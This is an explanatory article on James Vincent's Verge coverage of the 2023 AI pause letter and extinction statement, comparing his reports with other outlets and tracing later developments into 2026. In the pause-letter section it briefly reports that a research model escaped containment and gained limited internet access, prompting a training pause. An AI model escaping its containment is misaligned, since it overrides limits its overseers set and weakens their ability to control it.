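# James Vincent's reporting on the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

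## Who is James Vincent, and what were the two warnings he covered?

James Vincent is a journalist from London who covered artificial intelligence for The Verge, an American technology news site. In spring 2023 he reported on two public warnings about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the pause letter). In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Many of the best-known people in the field signed one or both. People have argued ever since about whether such warnings help the public prepare for a real danger or distract it from the damage AI already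 does.

### Vincent's work

Vincent was online science and tech editor at The Independent before he joined The Verge. In *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years*, Roush (2023) reported on 21 December 2023 that Vincent, who covered AI and machine learning (methods by which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer), was leaving. The length of his stay is slightly unclear because Roush gives eight years in the headline, nine in the first sentence, and no start date. Vincent is a former senior editor in Science Friday's short biography, *James Vincent*, but "Former Senior Reporter" on his author page at The Verge, which is presumably more reliable.

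His book *Beyond Measure*, a history of measurement, came out in 2022, and both The New Yorker and The Economist picked it as a book of the year. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Measuring up*, he treats measurements as personal and political, and as fallible as the people who make them. In April 2023 he expressed a similar suspicion of the numbers in names like GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Much of his other writing on AI from these months deals with effects he could check. Four weeks after the extinction statement he published *AI is killing the old web, and the new web struggles to be born* (2023), an essay on programs that produce text and images. He argued that companies take material from the open web, turn it into something cheaper and less reliable, and then compete with the sites that supplied it. To test the quality, he showed an AI-written market report on waterproof shoes to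 a moderator of Reddit's hiking forum, who called it filler and predicted "hurt feet on the trail". In an article on AI's electricity use dated 16 February 2024, after the news of his departure, Vincent gave an estimate for training one older model (just under 1,300 megawatt hours, about what 130 American homes use in a year) and warned that it might not apply to newer ones. These articles show that he was comfortable reporting on effects he could check, but they don't settle what he thought about extinction.

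### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI, the company at the centre of both stories, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Engineers train such a model by having a program repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The trained model writes by predicting the next word or piece of a word, adding it to the text, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Nobody enters the grammar or facts by hand, and nobody can tell what the model will do simply by reading its billions of internal numbers.

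Models trained with more text and computing power had generally been more capable, so companies kept training bigger ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* reported that it could pass most Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and that it scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam for lawyers. The pause letter is dated 22 March. Vincent published his report on the letter on 29 March and an article on OpenAI's reply on 14 April.

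In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (which include large language models), left Google so that he could talk freely about AI's dangers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, met President Biden and Vice President Harris. OpenAI's Sam Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate AI, and later that month he and two colleagues proposed an international agency similar to the one for nuclear energy. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, recounted these events in The New York Times on 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out. Heads of AI companies signed that statement six months after the first version of ChatGPT was released.

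### The pause letter

The institute's staff wrote the pause letter. They consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories saw the text only when the institute approached them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) presents the risks as four questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? These risks range from machine-made propaganda, which anyone with a chatbot could produce in 2023, to the replacement of humanity, which was a conjecture about systems nobody had built. The text does not contain the word "extinction".

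The institute argued for stopping because AI companies were racing to build systems that not even their makers could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It said nobody should build powerful systems without good grounds for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that larger possible effects require stronger grounds. It also said unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied, "That point is now."

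Then came the request: every AI laboratory should stop at once, for six months or longer, training any system "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to enforce them. The institute also wanted, on a longer view:

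- regulators dedicated to AI, and tracking of large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, and a system for auditing and certifying models
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Existing products could stay on the market, and most research could continue. The request applied only to the few companies able to train a model bigger than GPT-4.

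Two days after Vincent's report, the Future of Life Institute addressed what counts as more powerful than GPT-4 in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power and pausing runs above some threshold. This was workable in principle, but OpenAI had kept the details of GPT-4 private, so outsiders could not have known where the threshold lay. The institute also conceded that its wider programme would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and presented the pause as a way to gather political will for the rest. It seems fair to read the six months as a first request, with more to follow.

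Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the number at over 30,000. The counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810 in 2026. If the newsletter's figure is right, almost all of those signatures came within days. The totals may be unreliable, since pranksters had added false names and the institute vouched only for those at the top of the list. No pause followed. In September 2023, when the proposed six months had passed, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had lost the fight for a pause but might be winning a longer one over public opinion.

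### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's statement, by contrast, proposed no specific measures. Its full text is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The centre kept it short so that people who disagreed about remedies could still sign.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains in its preamble that experts and the public were already discussing many risks from AI, but people found it hard to speak up about the most severe ones. A list of respected signatories would make that easier and show how many others were worried. On this account, the list matters at least as much as the one-sentence statement itself.

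Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the first day. The Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so it avoided the prank signatures that had troubled the institute. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also signed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta and did not sign. None of Meta's other leaders signed either, as the centre noted in its release. Signatories from outside computing included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia.

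### Who signed what

The institute called for a specific action, with a deadline, a limit that companies were not to exceed, and a government ban as a fallback. The centre set a priority and left others to work out what it required. That difference probably explains much about who signed each warning.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | signed | signed |
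| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | signed | signed |
| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI | signed | signed |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and Twitter | signed | did not sign |
| Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple | signed | did not sign |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | did not sign | signed |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | did not sign | signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | did not sign | signed |

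Signing the pause letter would have committed Altman or Hassabis to halting their own companies' main project. The extinction statement required no such commitment. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2023) criticized the statement's lack of detail and argued that this was probably its appeal, because it made the technology sound powerful without restricting the companies. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance", but Meyer noted that the 22-word statement hardly had more.

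This is partly right, but it can't be the whole explanation. Altman had spent part of that same month asking for government licences for the largest models, which would restrict a company if the regulator enforced them seriously. He had not offered to stop developing the models, however. Hinton was still working for Google in March and later explained that he had held back from criticising companies while he was there, so the absence of his signature from the pause letter is weak evidence of what he believed. Bengio and Russell, who had helped with the pause letter, also signed the extinction statement, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two.

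### Existential risk, present harms and the distraction argument

In the debate that followed, "existential risk" means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The extinction statement is about the first, and the pause letter's last question, about losing control of civilisation, comes close to the second.

Present harms are the damage done by AI systems already in use. Vincent's *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’* (2023) gives mass surveillance, faulty crime-prediction software and misinformation as examples. Critics of the extinction statement had a longer list, which in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* included exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes.

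The distraction argument is the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Meyer presented the version about attention on the day the extinction statement appeared, quoting the linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about what corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet" (the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films). Bender's opposition was awkward for the Future of Life Institute because it had cited a paper of hers in the pause letter's first footnote as evidence that AI posed profound risks.

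Both organisations answered this criticism in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs among the harms that deserved work, and denied that anyone had to choose between present and future harms. The Center for AI Safety called it crucial to deal with the harms people were already suffering. These replies show that neither group dismissed present harms, but not that there is enough attention for both, which the critics doubted. Vincent never states the distraction argument outright in his articles on the two warnings, and he quotes none of the critics who made it.

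## How did Vincent report the pause letter and Altman's reply to it?

Vincent wrote about the pause letter twice. On 29 March 2023 he published a short news report that included his own prediction. His 14 April article began by reporting Sam Altman's answer to a question about the letter at an MIT event, but most of it is Vincent's argument about how people judge progress in AI.

### The report of 29 March

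The headline, *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, put Musk first, but Vincent reversed the order in his opening sentence, writing that "well-known AI researchers — and Elon Musk" had signed the letter. He also named the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the politician Andrew Yang, the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes an image generator.

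Vincent mentioned only Tallinn's connection to Skype, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Tallinn has sat on the institute's board since its founding and has given it money.

All the quotations in the report come from the letter. Vincent interviewed nobody and cited no outside critic, which is common in a quick report on a new document. More surprisingly, he hardly described the risks. He quoted the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" and the complaint that even the makers of these systems could not understand or control them. But he left out the letter's warnings about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, so someone who read only his report would not have learned which harms the signatories feared or how severe they were.

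### The names on the list

Vincent warned readers to be careful with new names on the list, because people had reportedly added some as a joke. His example was Altman, whom he called "partly responsible for the current race dynamic in AI". The warning was useful, since an early version of CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (2023) reported that Altman and Bill Gates had signed, and CNN had to correct it.

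The institute had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media early, and pranksters added fake signatures before the institute was ready. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, written for the news site Pirate Wires, reported that Altman and Gates were at the top of the list while the embargo was still in force. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared near the top. The institute eventually stopped displaying new signatures so that its checkers could catch up. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported two more impostors, one posing as the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the other as Meta's Yann LeCun.

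Some of the genuine signatories also supported the letter less fully than their signatures suggested. In WIRED's report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, Mostaque said it was time to "take a pause for the good of everyone", but he also tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, signed although existential dangers did not worry him personally. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University asked the institute to remove his name after one day. None of this is in Vincent's March report, though in April he noted that a number of signatories had criticised the letter.

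### Critics and Musk's money

Other reporters found critics on the first day. *Musk, scientists call for halt to AI race sparked by ChatGPT*, an Associated Press report by O'Brien (2023), quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell. He thought a pause was a good idea but that the letter was vague and did not take the problems of regulation seriously. He also called Musk "deeply hypocritical" for signing, because Tesla had fought against accountability for the faulty AI in its self-driving cars. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, carried the report as *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023).

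The same report showed that signatories disagreed about the danger. Marcus was not worried that machines would soon improve themselves beyond human control. He was more concerned about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists. Someone who expected extinction could sign the same text, so a list of famous signatories does not show what each of them feared. Vincent listed Marcus without describing his views.

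Vincent also did not mention who funded the institute, although his headline named Musk. Reuters reported on 29 March that the Musk Foundation was the institute's primary funder, according to the European Union's transparency register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. Kitco ran that report as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023). Reuters described the foundation similarly on 31 March in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, but later corrected the description to "a major donor". The main news in the 31 March report was that four researchers whose work the institute had cited, including three who co-wrote the paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", had concerns about the letter.

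The institute's own account explains part of the confusion. Musk paid for its first programme of research grants soon after it began in 2014, and Vice reports that he donated $10 million in 2015. But in 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave a large sum with no conditions, and the institute calls him "our largest donor by far". So by 2023 it was probably misleading to call the institute mainly Musk's project. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and found it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was using the letter to slow down competitors.

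Their suspicion had some basis. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018. In April, Insider reported that he had bought thousands of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for a project of his own. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, claimed that Musk and others wanted a pause so they could catch up. None of this makes the letter's arguments wrong or has any bearing on why Bengio or Russell supported it. But a report with Musk's name in the headline could have included a sentence on his donations and his history with OpenAI.

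### Was the letter "unlikely to have any effect"?

Vincent predicted that the letter was "unlikely to have any effect on the current climate in AI research", because companies such as Google and Microsoft were rushing out products and often setting aside their earlier concerns about safety and ethics. WIRED's report supports him on Google, which had withheld powerful language models on ethical grounds until that year. Excitement about ChatGPT and Microsoft's moves in web search then seemed to push it to hurry. Vincent also saw the letter as a sign of growing opposition to the "ship it now and fix it later" attitude, and thought this opposition might reach legislators.

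He was right about the companies, since no leading laboratory stopped training in 2023 in response to the letter. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to a pause, as Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*. Pichai called it "sort of a collective action problem". In such a problem, a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, even if all of them would be better off stopping together. The institute largely agreed. It believed the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and hoped a joint public promise would relieve that pressure.

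Geoffrey Hinton had a similar objection about countries. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported in June that Hinton thought the work would happen in China if American researchers stopped. In March, the institute had answered this kind of worry by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That answer is reasonable for a pause of exactly six months, but the letter called for "at least" six months, and its wider programme would have taken longer.

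Vincent's prediction was also easy to make, because even the letter's supporters shared it. Musk said at a conference in France on 16 June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record. In September, Tegmark told Semafor that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). It's hard to know how much weight to give this, since by then he had a motive to name a goal he had already reached. The letter calls for an immediate halt and, failing that, a government moratorium.

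Vincent's guess about politics proved fairly accurate. Tegmark pointed to Senate hearings, a coming international summit in Britain and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and he gave the letter much of the credit. But ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, and soon afterwards Hinton left Google and Altman himself called for regulation, so nobody can say how much of the change the letter caused.

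OpenAI did pause some of its work in 2026, for different reasons. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after it failed to contain a research model, which gained limited access to the internet. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in August that covered only some reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards its successes). Both pauses were brief and involved only OpenAI, whereas the institute had wanted every major developer to stop together, before anything went wrong, so that they could agree on safety rules.

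### Altman's reply

Altman responded to the pause letter at MIT on 13 April 2023, and Vincent reported his response the next day in *OpenAI's CEO confirms the company isn't training GPT-5* for The Verge. Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the ...". He called an earlier version "sort of silly" because it claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which he said it was not doing and would not do "for some time". He also said OpenAI was doing other things with GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out".

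Altman's complaint about technical detail was fair. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whose work the institute had cited, had told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. But Altman was an odd person to make the point, because his company had withheld the details needed for a more exact limit.

Altman's complaint about GPT-5 was about a mistake the institute had already fixed. WIRED had quoted the draft, which asked for a pause on models "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", and replaced the quotation with the final wording on the evening of 29 March. It also added a statement from OpenAI's spokesperson that the company was not training GPT-5. So the news in Vincent's headline was two weeks old, apart from Altman's assurance about the near future. Nor was OpenAI making a concession to the letter, since it had said on the day the letter came out that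 it was not training GPT-5.

Altman's last complaint was that a pause on training larger models would miss any new dangers created by work on a finished model. But OpenAI was doing that work itself, so the complaint could be turned against him. Vincent saw this, and told readers worried about safety to take little comfort from the delay to GPT-5. OpenAI was already connecting GPT-4 to the internet, and other companies were building tools that let AI systems act for their users.

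Vincent left out Altman's partial agreement with the letter, which made Altman seem more dismissive than he had been at MIT. Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) quoted him as saying that there were "parts of the thrust" he really agreed with, and that safety standards had to rise as capabilities grew. He added that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. That is about as long as the pause the institute wanted, but a company can train its next model while it tests a finished one.

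### The fallacy of version numbers

Vincent thought Altman's denial was "not a particularly meaningful statement". He blamed some of the confusion on what he called the fallacy of version numbers, the idea that "numbered tech updates reflect definite and ...". He traced this idea to consumer technology, where customers assume that a phone with a higher number must be better. People had begun to think the same way about language models, but OpenAI could improve GPT-4 for years without changing its name, or release a GPT-4.5 before GPT-5.

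Later events supported this point. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, almost 28 months after Altman spoke at MIT. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI called the new model a significant leap over all its earlier ones. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* that GPT-5's final training run took less computation than GPT-4.5's, despite its higher version number. Epoch AI attributed the difference to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI's total computation for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

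Vincent's argument was also a problem for the pause letter, although he didn't apply it there. The institute had used a version number, GPT-4, as the limit for the whole industry, and then suggested defining it more precisely by computation. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, regulators could have set a computation threshold that stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

Vincent also accused "hucksters" on Twitter of predicting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) within years "because the numbers keep getting bigger". Better-informed commentators, he wrote, did something similar when they drew a rising line on a graph with axes vaguely labelled "progress" and "time" and presented it as evidence. He said they relied on such rhetoric because many claims about superintelligence are "essentially unfalsifiable".

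This is the weakest part of the article. Vincent named no commentator and showed no graph, so readers could not judge whether he was being fair. Some of the claims can also be tested. In September 2023 Tegmark cited a forecast on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, which put artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at almost any task) in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of it. A forecast with a date can turn out to be wrong, though people may argue about what would count. The prediction that Vincent mocked also looks less foolish than it did in 2023, even if the reasons he attributed to it were bad. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI were discussing how far beyond human ability companies should allow AI to go.

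Vincent added that he did not mean "to dismiss fears about AI safety". He accepted that the systems were improving rapidly and were not fully under human control. But he argued that some reasons for worrying were better than others, and that discussion should concentrate on what the systems can and can't do and how this may change.

### Better yardsticks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a measure of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was about five minutes for GPT-4 and a little over two hours for GPT-5. Across many models, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A graph of these results also goes up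 and to the right, but one axis is in minutes and hours, and the next model could fall below the line. The measure doesn't show how far success at software tasks carries over to other work, or what happens when a job needs a success rate above 50%.

The companies still do not agree on how to measure AI's ability. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

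Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. GPT-5 had already shown how much a company could gain from post-training. Kaplan's objection is close to Vincent's from 2023 that a single figure may leave out the abilities people are worried about, though Vincent's concerned a version number and Kaplan's a technical measure. This time Altman, who had complained in 2023 that the institute's limit was imprecise, was proposing a limit himself.

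Vincent ended his April article by arguing that even if governments could somehow enforce a ban on new systems, "society has its hands full with the systems currently available". He asked whether it mattered that GPT-5 wasn't coming yet "when GPT-4 is still not fully understood". A supporter of the pause could have agreed with all of this, because if nobody fully understood GPT-4, that was a good reason not to hurry with its successor. Stone, who had signed the letter without any fear of extinction, told WIRED that people needed some experience of how these models could be used and misused "before racing to build the next one".

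## How did Vincent report the extinction statement?

Vincent's report on the extinction statement, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, came out on 30 May 2023, the same day as the statement. It is about 500 words long. As in March, he interviewed nobody, but this time he explained what the signatories feared and gave a paragraph to people who disagreed with them.

### The signatories and LeCun

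The subheading describes the statement as "another high-profile warning about AI risk that will divide experts". Editors often write subheadings, so the prediction may not be Vincent's own. The statement did divide experts immediately, which was easy to predict because the pause letter had already divided them.

Vincent named Altman, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio as signatories. He added that Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed "at the time of writing". Neither Vincent nor Roose in The New York Times gave LeCun's reasons, so a reader of either report might have supposed that he just hadn't signed yet.

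In fact LeCun thought the warnings were overblown. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quoted a tweet in which he said AI researchers' most common reaction to "these prophecies of doom" was "face palming". Two weeks later, Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* LeCun's view that an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous".

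LeCun's tweet also conflicts with the main quotation in Vincent's report, which came from Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks called it a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers" in the field, and said that many people expressed their concerns only in private. He described the statement as a "coming-out" for them. Neither he nor LeCun gave any figures to support their opposing claims about what their colleagues thought. The signatures show that more than a handful of people were worried, but they can't show what most researchers believed, because a list of signatories is not a survey.

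Roose reported that the centre first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Vincent left this out. The sequence fits Hendrycks's account, since an employee who had kept quiet would presumably find it easier to sign after Hinton. Gathering signatures this way is also a reason not to treat the signatories as a cross-section of the field.

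### Why the statement proposed no remedy

Vincent attributed the statement's brevity to the pause letter's reception. He wrote that some experts had thought the letter overstated the risk, while others accepted the risk but disliked the proposed remedy. Hendrycks wanted to avoid such disagreements. He did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because doing so "dilutes the message". Vincent took Hendrycks's remarks from Roose's interview and credited The New York Times.

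Leaving out a remedy addressed only the objections of people who had disliked the pause letter's remedy. Those who thought the letter overstated the risk would probably like the new statement even less, since it explicitly mentioned extinction and the letter had not. Vincent's summary also omits the critics who thought the letter focused on the wrong risks. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development, had responded in March that the harms from AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies using it. Popular Science noted that DAIR recirculated this response on the day of the extinction statement.

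According to Roose's slightly fuller account, Hendrycks hoped to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks as well as how to prevent them. The statement does not explain how AI might cause extinction, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a weapon could sign it alongside someone who feared a system that nobody could switch off, although the two might want different precautions.

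As a result, governments learned very little from the statement about what to do. Hendrycks was a bit more specific in the Center for AI Safety's press release, where he called for "guardrails", new institutions, and as much effort as countries had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. Vincent used none of this, but he did point out that the statement suggested no way to reduce the threat.

### The two positions

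Vincent sounded rather tired of the debate. He wrote that its outlines were familiar and its details "often interminable" and based on hypothetical scenarios. He then gave each side about 70 words.

As Vincent presented the advocates' case, systems such as large language models are improving quickly, which many experts take as evidence that AI will become much more intelligent, and once AI is sophisticated enough, it may become impossible to control. He did not explain how a loss of control would lead to extinction, which a newcomer would most want explained. Roose saw a similar gap in the advocates' own statements, writing that researchers who predicted large disruptions "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". In April Vincent had mocked people who treated a rising line on a graph as proof of what was coming, but here he passed on a similar inference without comment.

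The sceptics in his report dispute only the first step. They point out that AI can't handle even "relatively mundane tasks" such as driving a car, and ask what chance it has of matching every other human accomplishment "in the coming years". If they were right, dangerous systems would be further away, but their argument gives no reason to think that such systems would be safe.

Vincent did not name any of these sceptics. He also made their claim about self-driving cars in his own voice, writing that "fully self-driving cars are still far from a reality" despite years of effort and billions in investment.

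In his last paragraph, Vincent wrote that both camps agreed AI already posed threats even if it never improved, and he listed mass surveillance, faulty "predictive policing" and misinformation. This is accurate. The centre's press release mentions misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and Popular Science quoted Hendrycks's view that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to prioritise them exclusively. Vincent's point also holds whichever side is right about the future of AI.

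But people who agree that a harm exists can still disagree about how much attention it should get. This was one of the main disputes about the statement. The BBC reported that many experts considered the fear of extinction unrealistic and "a distraction" from problems such as bias in existing systems. Vincent mentioned present harms only as common ground, so his readers would not have learned that anyone objected to the statement for distracting from them.

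### How other reporters covered it

Goudarzi (2023) wrote about the statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Her article, Roose's report and the Popular Science article differ from Vincent's report mainly in whom they quote.

| | Supporters quoted | Critics quoted | Where the critics appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent, The Verge | Hendrycks, from The New York Times | none by name | the second-to-last paragraph |
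| Roose, The New York Times | Hendrycks and Altman | none by name | two sentences in the middle |
| Goudarzi, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | none | the linguist Emily Bender | near the end, after Goudarzi's own doubts |
| Popular Science | Hendrycks | Dylan Baker of DAIR and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff | the headline and much of the text |

Vincent gave the sceptics more room than Roose did, in a shorter report. Roose immediately followed his two sentences about them with the opposing view that AI had already surpassed people in some areas. But both reporters set some of the most famous names in computing against anonymous "skeptics", so the sides look less equal than 70 words each would suggest. A reader could look up Hinton's record but could not judge the expertise of the people who disagreed with him.

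Lack of time doesn't fully explain the missing names. Popular Science interviewed Baker, which takes some effort, but the BBC used LeCun's tweet and an earlier comment to the BBC from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Vincent could have done the same without interviewing anyone.

Vincent also left out the question of motive. Roose remarked on the "unusual position" of executives who warned about a technology they were racing to build. Goudarzi asked why companies would release and keep improving something that frightened them so much, and suggested it might be time to "put the brakes on". The critics in Popular Science called the statement self-serving. Vincent had described Altman in March as partly responsible for the race in AI, so the idea was not new to him, but in May he gave Altman's and Hassabis's job titles without commenting on their position.

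The more critical articles had weaknesses too. Goudarzi quoted no supporters of the statement and did not explain why they expected AI to become dangerous. She wrote that language models "aren't very good at innovating", a judgment that has held up even worse than the one about cars. Popular Science was the only one of the four to quote named people on both sides, although the word "hype" in its headline favoured the critics.

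### Self-driving cars in 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses a state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

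Whether this refutes Vincent's sentence depends on what "fully self-driving" means. The cars have nobody in the driver's seat, but they carry passengers only within set service areas. Waymo enlarged these areas by nearly 250 square miles in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Remote staff assisted cars at 161,824 stops from July to September, roughly one for every 200 miles driven, according to Hubbard's figures. Waymo had also halted its freeway service for more than two months before resuming it at the end of July.

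A car that can drive anywhere a human can, without help, therefore still doesn't exist. By that strict definition, Vincent's sentence would still be almost correct today. The sceptics' argument holds up less well, because they said AI could not handle driving at all, and a service with 51,000 rides a day in one state plainly handles much of it. Waymo may well be losing money (the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026), but that has no bearing on the sceptics' argument, which was about ability.

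A deeper flaw in the argument, visible in 2023, was the assumption that machines would master tasks roughly in order of how hard people find them, so that a system unable to drive had no hope of doing anything harder. Roboticists had known since the 1980s that this is often wrong. Machines find it hard to move about in a messy physical world, which people do easily, but are well suited to some tasks that people find very hard. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

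### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important points at which a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. This tells mathematicians how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

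The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as experts had stated it, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein did his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors, as he recorded in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

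Alpöge had guided Claude in this for months, according to a report cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of experts' reactions. The same report contrasted his method with OpenAI's in October, when the company released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. Self-driving cars had been a poor guide to what other AI systems would soon do, since AI was solving problems that had defeated generations of mathematicians while Waymo's cars still needed a person's help every 200 miles.

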